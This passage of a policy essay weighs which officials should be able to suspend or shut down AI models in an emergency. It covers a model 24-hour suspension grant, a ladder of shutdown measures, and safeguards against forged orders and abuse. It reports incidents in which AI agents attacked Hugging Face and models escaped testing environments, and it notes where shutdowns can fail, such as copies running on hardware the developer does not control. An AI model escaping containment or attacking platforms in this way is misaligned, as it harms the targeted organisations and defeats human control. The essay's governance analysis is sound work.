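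Strict liability would discourage justified action too. In the invented hospital case, C was 50 and L was 450, which gave a threshold of 10%. If the duty director also feared a personal penalty for a false alarm that felt like another 400 units of harm, C would rise to 450 and the threshold to 450/900, or 50%. A better rule would punish people who lie but protect those who make honest mistakes. Knowingly making a false statement to the US government is already a crime, punishable in most cases by up to five years in prison.

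A contact log makes it easier to prove that an official who used emergency authority lied about being unable to reach the leader. The log should record the time, channel and result of each call, and someone outside the official's office should keep it. Because a dishonest official could deliberately call an empty office, the leader's own staff should place the calls and record where the leader was.

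Drills test whether the log, the codes and the telephone numbers work. In some drills, the leader should answer on the last attempt, so that holders practise giving the decision back. Others should present weak evidence, because holders who only rehearse acting may come to think acting is the correct answer. Everyone involved needs an unmistakable way to tell a drill from an emergency, as Hawaii's missile alert showed.

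A leader who loses confidence in a holder must be able to revoke the authority quickly. The leader should tell both the holder and the companies that would carry out an order, because anyone who has not heard about the revocation may still obey the holder. Technicians should also cancel the holder's codes.

### Forged orders and deceived holders

Even if the holder of emergency authority is honest, a criminal might impersonate them and order a company to switch off a model that hospitals or network defenders depend on. The company should confirm any order by calling back on a number it received in advance, never one that came with the order. Recognising a voice or face on a call is poor proof of identity, because software can imitate both.

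An attacker could also deceive the holder of emergency authority by faking evidence of an emergency and cutting the leader's communications at the same time, which would appear to meet both conditions for using it. Lost contact alone should therefore never count as evidence of an attack, although the Atlantic commander's orders in the 1950s came close to allowing this.

### A model grant for a 24-hour suspension

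The grant below assumes that a statute already lets the head of government suspend an AI model and delegate that power. The numbers are suggestions.

| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| **Holder.** The director of the national cybersecurity agency holds this authority, or the deputy director if the director cannot be reached within five minutes. Neither may subdelegate it. | Naming posts avoids a gap when somebody resigns. The ban on subdelegation limits the number of people who could make a mistake. |
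| **Danger.** Two independent sources, one outside the agency, must give strong reason to believe that a model is causing or will imminently cause deaths or serious damage to essential services, and that suspending it would help. | The holder can act before people die. Requiring an outside source makes deception and shared errors less likely. |
| **No contact.** The leader's duty office must have tried two channels for ten minutes without reaching the leader or a lawful successor. The holder must expect serious harm before either could decide. A leader who is still considering the matter has been reached. | The holder does not certify the leader's absence and cannot overrule a leader who wants more time. |
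| **Permitted acts.** The holder may suspend the model, or part of its use, by the least disruptive measure that would work. The holder may not order anyone to delete the model or its records. | The company can restore the service, and investigators keep the evidence. |
| **Forbidden purposes.** The holder may not use this authority to punish a company, gain an advantage in negotiations, suppress lawful speech or influence an election. | A court can compare the order with a written list. |
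| **Authentication.** The company must verify the order, and any cancellation, through codes and contacts exchanged in advance. | A stranger cannot stop or restart a model with a convincing telephone call. |
| **Record.** The holder must write or dictate reasons before giving the order. The duty office must keep the contact log and send a copy to an independent inspector. | The holder cannot invent the reasons later or edit the log. |
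| **Reporting.** The duty office must keep trying to reach the leader. The holder must tell government and opposition leaders in the legislature within six hours and publish the order within 24. | The opposition has a reason to ask questions that the governing party might avoid. |
| **End.** The suspension lapses 24 hours after the time on the order. The leader or a successor may cancel it sooner or ratify it for up to seven days. If neither can be reached, a judge may extend it by one day at a time. The holder may not issue another order on the same facts. | Nobody can keep the model offline by doing nothing or by issuing a chain of short orders. |
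| **Challenge.** The company and seriously affected users may apply to a judge at once, but the order stays in force until the judge rules. | The federal bill's petition and appeal rights belong only to the company. Keeping the order in force prevents delay from defeating it. |
| **Liability.** The holder is not personally liable for an honest mistake within the grant, but loses this protection by lying or knowingly exceeding it. The government must compensate those who suffer serious loss from an unjustified order. | Fear of ruin should not stop a justified order, and the government should bear the cost of a bad one. |
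| **Review.** The inspector must publish a report within 30 days, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. | A short order may end before any court can hear a challenge. |
| **Upkeep.** The duty office must run two drills a year. The leader may revoke the grant at any time. It lapses after one year, or 30 days after a new leader takes office, unless the leader renews it with written reasons. | Each leader has to decide whether to trust the holders. Eisenhower's instructions simply carried on under Kennedy. |

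The safeguards that apply before the order have to be completed in the time available. If the duty office makes its calls while the agency checks the evidence, both could finish in ten minutes. Suppose the director then takes five minutes to decide and record reasons, the company takes five to verify the order, and its engineers take ten to suspend the model. The model would be suspended 30 minutes after somebody detects the danger, or 35 if the deputy has to take over. The grant could therefore help in an emergency that does its damage in an hour, but not in one that does it in 20 minutes, when the company would have to act on its own or rely on an automatic cut-off.

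## Should officials below the head of government be able to stop an AI system?

The federal bill would give a cabinet secretary standing authority over AI systems, and California's plan would give something similar to a state official whom nobody has yet named. The case for doing so depends on five premises:

1. Some AI emergencies move faster than a head of government can decide.
2. An order to stop the system would work.
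3. Officials could cheaply reverse an order that turned out to be a mistake.
4. An official below the head of government could judge the evidence.
5. Checks could contain misuse of the power.

Giving lower officials the power to stop an AI system is useful only if leaders might not have time to decide and an order to stop would work. Easy reversal, good judgment and strong checks can partly make up for one another. For example, an official with middling judgment does less harm if a mistaken order lasts only an hour.

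### Whether AI emergencies outrun leaders

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, point to the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. Lieu (2026) writes in *AI is already too powerful* that the attack involved tens of thousands of actions. Hugging Face and OpenAI say it ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

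The nine-day delay came from detecting the attack and tracing its source, not from contacting leaders. Hugging Face knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, and until 20 July nobody could have told the president which company's system to stop. If officials had saved half an hour by not having to telephone him, the delay would have been about 0.2% shorter. Once OpenAI made the link, it moved to contain the agents without waiting for a government order, so an official's power to compel it would have mattered only if it had refused.

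The sponsors could fairly reply that somebody may notice the next attack on its first morning. Even 20,000 actions spread evenly over three days would come to about 280 an hour, so an hour spent finding and briefing a leader would matter. But the July breach does not show that such an emergency has happened, and no AI incident made public so far appears to have depended on whether a head of government could be reached.

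The June order against Fable and Mythos is no better evidence, because President Trump was available. But a clear legal power, whoever held it, might have spared officials some of the hours they spent asking Anthropic to withdraw the models.

The sponsors' case is stronger on the need for clear legal authority. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) quotes Lieu's demand for "clear authority and process". Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising Alan Rozenshtein's article on the June order, notes that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. A statute could provide that framework, but it could just as easily give the decision to the president as to lower officials.

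The number of incidents may be a better reason than speed to involve a lower official. A press release from the Governor of California refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. A president cannot study dozens of cases a year, many of which may need only a suspended account or a blocked connection. But a president can find time to consider a rare proposal to switch off a model that millions of people use, unless the decision must be made within minutes.

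### The ladder of responses

The June order worked because Anthropic was able and willing to comply. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), considers what would happen if the developer could not or would not act, and ranks the possible responses from mildest to most drastic.

| Response | Who would carry it out | What could prevent it |
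|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system | The developer or the company using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect the system voluntarily, or cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | Nobody has a full list of its accounts |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on computers the developer does not control |
| Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or does not answer, and a court order takes time |
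| Compel network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchange points and data centre landlords | Many companies must act, under laws that fit badly or that nobody has tested |
| Cut the electricity | A utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the computers are abroad |

In the main example, a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm under an ordinary business arrangement, and the firm adapts it and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted system or its hardware. If the system then goes wrong, ordering the developer to stop it achieves nothing. The official holding the authority would have to reach the firm or the data centre's operator, and either might be unreachable at night or might want legal advice first.

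The federal bill would work badly in this example. A mid-sized firm would probably earn less than $500 million a year from the system, so an order could not bind it. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* quotes an interviewee who finds the high threshold reassuring because few companies will reach it. A small firm worried about paperwork would welcome that, but the threshold also leaves the secretary without power over the only company that can reach the machines. The bill might lead developers to keep a way to shut down models they license to others, though that depends on the detailed rules.

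If companies do not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to stop an AI system is through the courts. They regard cutting power from the grid as a weak backstop at best, and conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connections. It may also be hard to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

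This is a serious objection to plans that rely on electricity, but it doesn't show that every order would fail. Colgan and colleagues deliberately studied a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. They expect officials might quickly disregard the legal and organisational obstacles in a much graver emergency. In many ordinary cases, the developer controls the model and would obey, so the order would never reach the last step.

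*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), groups the ways to stop an AI system by layer, from chips and buildings to networks and software. At each layer, an "intervention owner" has technical control over a way to stop the system, and may not be the company that made the model. Each layer also allows narrow and broad measures. A network company can temporarily block one internet address or break the connections between many, and a data centre operator can disconnect a single chip or everything in the building.

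Whoever issues an order must match the measure to the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues list what the official needs to know: where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. An official who starts looking for telephone numbers only after the emergency begins could easily lose the time that standing authority was supposed to save. Much of the power's value depends on preparing and testing contacts in advance.

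Orders that require many companies to act are especially unreliable. Suppose ten network companies must all disconnect a site, and each has a 95% chance of doing so in time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do so is about 60%. An order to one developer or the operator of one building avoids that problem.

Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals settle who should decide to stop a system but not how to carry out the decision. This was a fair criticism of much of the debate in October, but California's advisers have since answered part of it. The state consulted four outside experts: Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; Rob Reich of Stanford University; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. They recommended requiring developers of large systems to demonstrate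 that they can shut down their models, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Such a demonstration would not cover a licensed copy in someone else's building, but it would reveal a broken shutdown mechanism before anyone needed it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that any of this would help much in a real emergency. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* quotes him saying it is "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also notes that American law does not govern Chinese systems. He is right that officials would often be late, as the July chronology suggests. But an order that arrives on the second day of a three-day attack still has some value, and the limits of American jurisdiction are no reason to leave a dangerous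 American system running.

In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues that a shutdown power can apply fully only to models that a company hosts itself and whose weights it keeps private, so any evaluation of open models has to happen before they are published. She therefore wants officials to show, before they restrict an American model, that open or foreign models don't already have the same ability.

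Her test suits a dispute like the one in June, when the danger was that customers might misuse an ability that other models perhaps also had. It doesn't suit a case where a system is itself damaging a hospital's network, because stopping that system stops the damage even if a competitor sells an equally capable model that nobody is using for an attack. A law that applied her test to both situations would delay the order to stop the system in the more urgent one.

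### The cost of a mistaken suspension

Suspending an AI model can be slow to reverse. The company can usually restart it within hours, but officials have to agree first, and in June that took 18 days.

Some losses also remain after the model returns. According to Maldonado, British lawmakers noted that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable when it disappeared. Few of them can have depended heavily on a model that was three days old. But a hospital that had spent two years building a model into the way it reads scans might no longer have enough radiologists on shift to manage without it. Restoring the service would not undo any harm to a patient whose diagnosis came a day late.

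The Indian Express (2026) warns that power grids and financial systems are so interconnected that abruptly shutting down AI systems could disrupt daily life and perhaps make cyberattacks easier. If so, a mistaken order might cause much the same kind of emergency it was meant to stop. An official relying only on a report about the dangerous model would miss this risk, because the report would probably not list the power companies that use the model.

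In the threshold formula, the harm from a false alarm (C) rises as more organisations come to depend on a model. But the loss that a suspension could prevent (L) may rise too, since a faulty model can do more damage when it is running in thousands of places. Wide use therefore does not by itself show whether an official should be quicker or slower to act.

Organisations can reduce C by preparing to work without a model. Maldonado expects prudent buyers to split work among suppliers and to hesitate before putting the most capable American models into critical operations. She argues that this lowers productivity. It does, but a hospital that can switch suppliers also suffers less when its main supplier has an ordinary breakdown. TechTarget reports that some companies are already adding provisions similar to a kill switch to their contracts with AI vendors. A government that wants the power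 to suspend models could reasonably require hospitals and utilities to rehearse losing one, just as hospitals test their backup generators. The substitute must be independent, because a second product built on the same model would stop at the same time.

Maldonado's most troubling point is that foreign customers can turn to Chinese companies' open models, which no American official can recall. A customer who switches for that reason may not return when the suspension ends. It is hard to estimate how many would leave, and some might prefer a supplier whose government can stop a dangerous product. But officials who treat suspension as a harmless precaution are ignoring a loss of customers that grows with repeated suspensions.

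Narrow measures usually cause much less disruption than a full shutdown. Maldonado suggests putting extra safeguards around the specific dangerous behaviour while the company prepares a fix, or restricting the most capable models to approved users. She notes that Mythos returned on roughly those terms, which shows that a global shutdown was not the only option. But a narrow measure requires good information, and officials have the least information in the first hour, when speed matters most. An official who knows which account or function is causing the damage can suspend that alone, while one who knows only that a model is involved may have to suspend the whole model.

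A suspension can be reversed with little harm only when it is short or partial and the system's users have a working substitute. A full suspension with no end date, like the one in June, doesn't meet those conditions.

### Who could judge the evidence

The director of a cyber agency has the most relevant experience of emergency orders. CISA's director has several times told departments to disconnect equipment, and has staff who know how to write instructions that technicians can follow. But the director's expertise is in networks, and CISA would need help interpreting evidence that a model is behaving strangely, which is different from evidence that somebody has broken into a server.

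A minister, or in the United States a cabinet secretary, usually knows less about the technology than a technical official but has a better claim to weigh the consequences. In June, for example, somebody had to decide whether the harm a shutdown might prevent outweighed the loss to users, which no laboratory test could settle. A minister must defend such a decision to a legislature, which a technical official may never have to do. But a minister depends on a briefing and may be as hard to reach as the head of government.

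A technical institute is best placed to establish what a model can do. The Atlantic Council article on the Fable shutdown proposes that Congress divide the work among agencies. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, would review the models, and BIS could enforce a restriction only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. CISA would contribute data on threats. The department with the legal power could then no longer act on a company's telephone call or a minister's suspicion alone.

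The same article admits that CAISI is underfunded and has no confirmed director. It also warns that if tests are tied to enforcement, companies may stop sharing information because a disclosure could lead to an order against them. It recommends review thresholds that do not depend on what companies volunteer. That would help, although testers would still need the companies' cooperation to understand an unfamiliar model quickly.

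An institute's help is also limited because its tests measure what a model can do, whereas an official in an emergency needs to know what a particular copy is doing now. The developer's records, the victim's network logs and the institute's knowledge of the model are all relevant, but no single organisation is likely to hold all three.

Private auditors struggle to stay independent of the AI companies they test. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous, who works for the testing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories. California's advisers suggest that state officials could assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose who tests them. If an auditor's opinion could help trigger a suspension, a company that chose its own auditor would have a strong reason to pick a lenient one.

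A proposed California ballot measure would have given the decision to experts. The state's official summary, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (Attorney General of California, 2026), describes a commission of seven appointed members with specified expertise. The commission could have issued emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophic harm, according to California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature.

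In an emergency, a committee need not be harder to reach than one person. Suppose each of its seven members can join a call within half an hour 70% of the time, independently of the others. If any four could act together, enough members would be available about 87% of the time. But they would then have to agree, and four experts seeing fragmentary evidence for the first time may not do so quickly.

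A better arrangement would use each of these people for what they do well. The institute would say what the evidence shows, the cyber agency's director would order a short measure if necessary, and a minister would decide whether to continue it. This follows the advice, drawn from NORAD's false alarms, to separate recognising an attack from responding to one. In a very fast emergency, the institute might have to give its first opinion orally, but somebody should still write it down within hours, because Maldonado is right that a company should not lose its product on verbal claims alone.

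### Whether checks can contain misuse

Thierer thinks the power itself is dangerous because a government that can switch off a communications technology could use that ability against speech it dislikes. He told Reason that a mandatory kill switch would be "extraordinarily dangerous" if abused. His argument applies even to ordinary officials, because a power created for rare disasters is also available at other times, such as when a company has embarrassed the government.

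The June order gives this worry some support. In March, according to the Atlantic Council, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and the two sides were in litigation over it. The government may still have had a genuine safety concern, but outsiders couldn't easily tell, because the department published neither its evidence nor its criteria. The same problem could arise in a state. In the week that California published its recommendations, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. If Bonta could also suspend OpenAI's models, the company would naturally suspect him of using that power to get a better settlement.

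The Atlantic Council proposal would require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before an emergency order. The finding would go to the commerce and intelligence committees of both houses of Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The government would also have to publish its criteria in advance, including how severe a fault must be to count as a national emergency rather than one the company can patch.

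Most of this is sensible, and publishing the criteria would probably do the most good. The 30-day limit would have made less difference than it seems, because Anthropic had its models back within 19 days, before the order would have expired. A known end date might still have strengthened Anthropic's position in the talks. The model grant's 24-hour limit is much safer for a lower official acting alone. The requirement for "ongoing" harm has the same drawback as the federal bill, because officials could not act before the harm begins.

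In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Their objection is hard to dismiss, because vague authority may lead a cautious official to hesitate, as the air-defence officers did on 11 September, or an ambitious one to treat whatever the law leaves unclear as permission. A legislature that cannot agree on these questions should not pass the law and hope that officials will answer them during an emergency.

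Klaassen and Frazier also cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. Such public fear could push a director to act too readily, much as the fear of blame for a riot pushes local officials in India to cut off the internet. A penalty for bad faith doesn't correct this, because an official who acts out of fear can still be acting in good faith.

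Threats seem to be the hardest abuse to check. An official who tells a company that an order is coming may get what he wants without issuing one, which leaves no order to expire, for a judge to review or for an inspector to audit. The 90-minute deadline that Anthropic reportedly faced in June came before any letter. A law could require officials to record every request to suspend a model, including informal ones, and to send the record to the inspector who reviews formal orders. Companies would have to report these requests too, since an official making an improper threat has little reason to record it.

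Thierer also warns that a legal requirement can become a "false baseline of safety", so that companies meet the government's standard and stop competing to exceed it. This sometimes happens with regulation, and checks on officials would not prevent it. But the objection applies to laws that require particular safety measures, and a legislature could give an official emergency authority without requiring any such measures.

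Checks can probably contain the misuse of short, public, narrowly defined orders. They are much less reliable against long suspensions, which give a company under pressure time to make concessions, or against private threats.

### Three alternatives

Developers could instead be made responsible for stopping their own systems. A developer has the controls and most of the information, and can act without checking whether a call from Washington is genuine. OpenAI proposed this arrangement to California, and the state's advisers also want the company to act first. Refineries and chemical plants, which Feldgoise and colleagues mention, offer a precedent because their safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions.

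However, a developer may hesitate to interrupt a profitable service, or may not know that its system is causing harm. OpenAI took a week after the July attack ended to connect it with its own agents, and a company cannot act on a duty to stop a system until it knows about the problem. Lieu and Moran argue that safety planning cannot depend only on voluntary commitments. A legal duty with serious penalties would meet part of that objection, but somebody in government still needs the power to act when a company refuses or cannot be found.

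The head of government could instead have a deputy always on call, with authority to decide any emergency in the leader's name. In the invented hospital case, if a deputy answered within five minutes, the technicians would finish after 55 minutes, just inside the 60-minute deadline. An official on duty would save only five minutes more. The deputy would also be useful in emergencies unrelated to AI, and could be a senior politician who answers to the public.

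Having a deputy decide when the leader cannot be reached is a strong alternative to giving an agency standing authority, and it deserves more attention than it has received in the debate over kill switches, but it has practical drawbacks. If a deputy must always be awake and near a secure telephone, covering the 168 hours in a week takes at least five people working 40 hours each. An American president who relied on the general delegation statute would have to choose these deputies from department heads and other Senate-confirmed officials. Each would also need enough training to understand a technical briefing, and might still take longer to decide than a specialist.

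Governments could also limit lower officials to short and partial measures. An official might suspend an account, disable one function or slow the system for an hour while somebody finds a minister. If harm rises in proportion to how much of the service is affected and for how long, mistakenly suspending the whole service for a day does 240 times as much harm as mistakenly suspending a tenth of it for an hour.

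That calculation may tempt an official to issue a great many orders, since each one does almost no harm, but the harm adds up for users who lose a tenth of their service every week. A partial measure may also prove too weak, as CISA's temporary fixes for the Ivanti gateways did, so the official needs a quick way to ask a minister or the on-call deputy for something stronger.

These alternatives work better together. The developer's duty should come first because the developer is fastest. A technical official could hold standing authority for short, partial measures, which would deal with the many small incidents and allow more time to respond to a large one. An on-call deputy could approve a full suspension when the leader had no time to decide. A lower official would then need the power to suspend a whole model without approval only if the deputy was also out of reach. That situation is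 much rarer, and a 24-hour pre-delegation would suit it.

### Whether network isolation is different

The case for giving officials standing authority to isolate a network depends on whose network it is. The case is strong for a government's own systems, because the government owns or pays for them, the affected departments can complain, and a technician can reconnect most equipment quickly. CISA's director already has this authority over civilian agencies.

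Another advantage of isolating the target of an attack, rather than suspending a model, is that nobody needs to know where the attack is coming from. Hugging Face could protect its own servers in July before anyone at OpenAI understood whose agents were responsible. A hospital or water company can do the same, and will often be the best judge of which connections it can do without. A useful law might protect such organisations from liability for disconnecting in good faith, and let a cyber agency order them to disconnect if they failed to act. A hospital would need an exception for any connection that patients' lives depended on.

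Isolating the source is harder to justify because cutting off a shared data centre would also cut off its other customers, which could include a clinic or a payroll company. Colgan and colleagues place compelled disconnection above shutting down the model or the facility on their ladder, partly because it needs so many private companies to cooperate. An official should normally have to try the developer and the data centre's operator before giving such an order.

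The case for giving lower officials emergency authority is weakest when they would use it to cut off the public's internet access. According to Reason, opponents of a 2010 proposal for an emergency power over the internet feared that it would threaten speech and create a single point of failure. India's experience suggests that the fear about speech was reasonable. People who lose access to an AI model can usually use another one or do the work by hand, but people who lose the internet may be unable to call for help, find out what has happened or complain about the order. Lower officials should not have standing authority to shut down the internet across a whole district or country because of an AI emergency.
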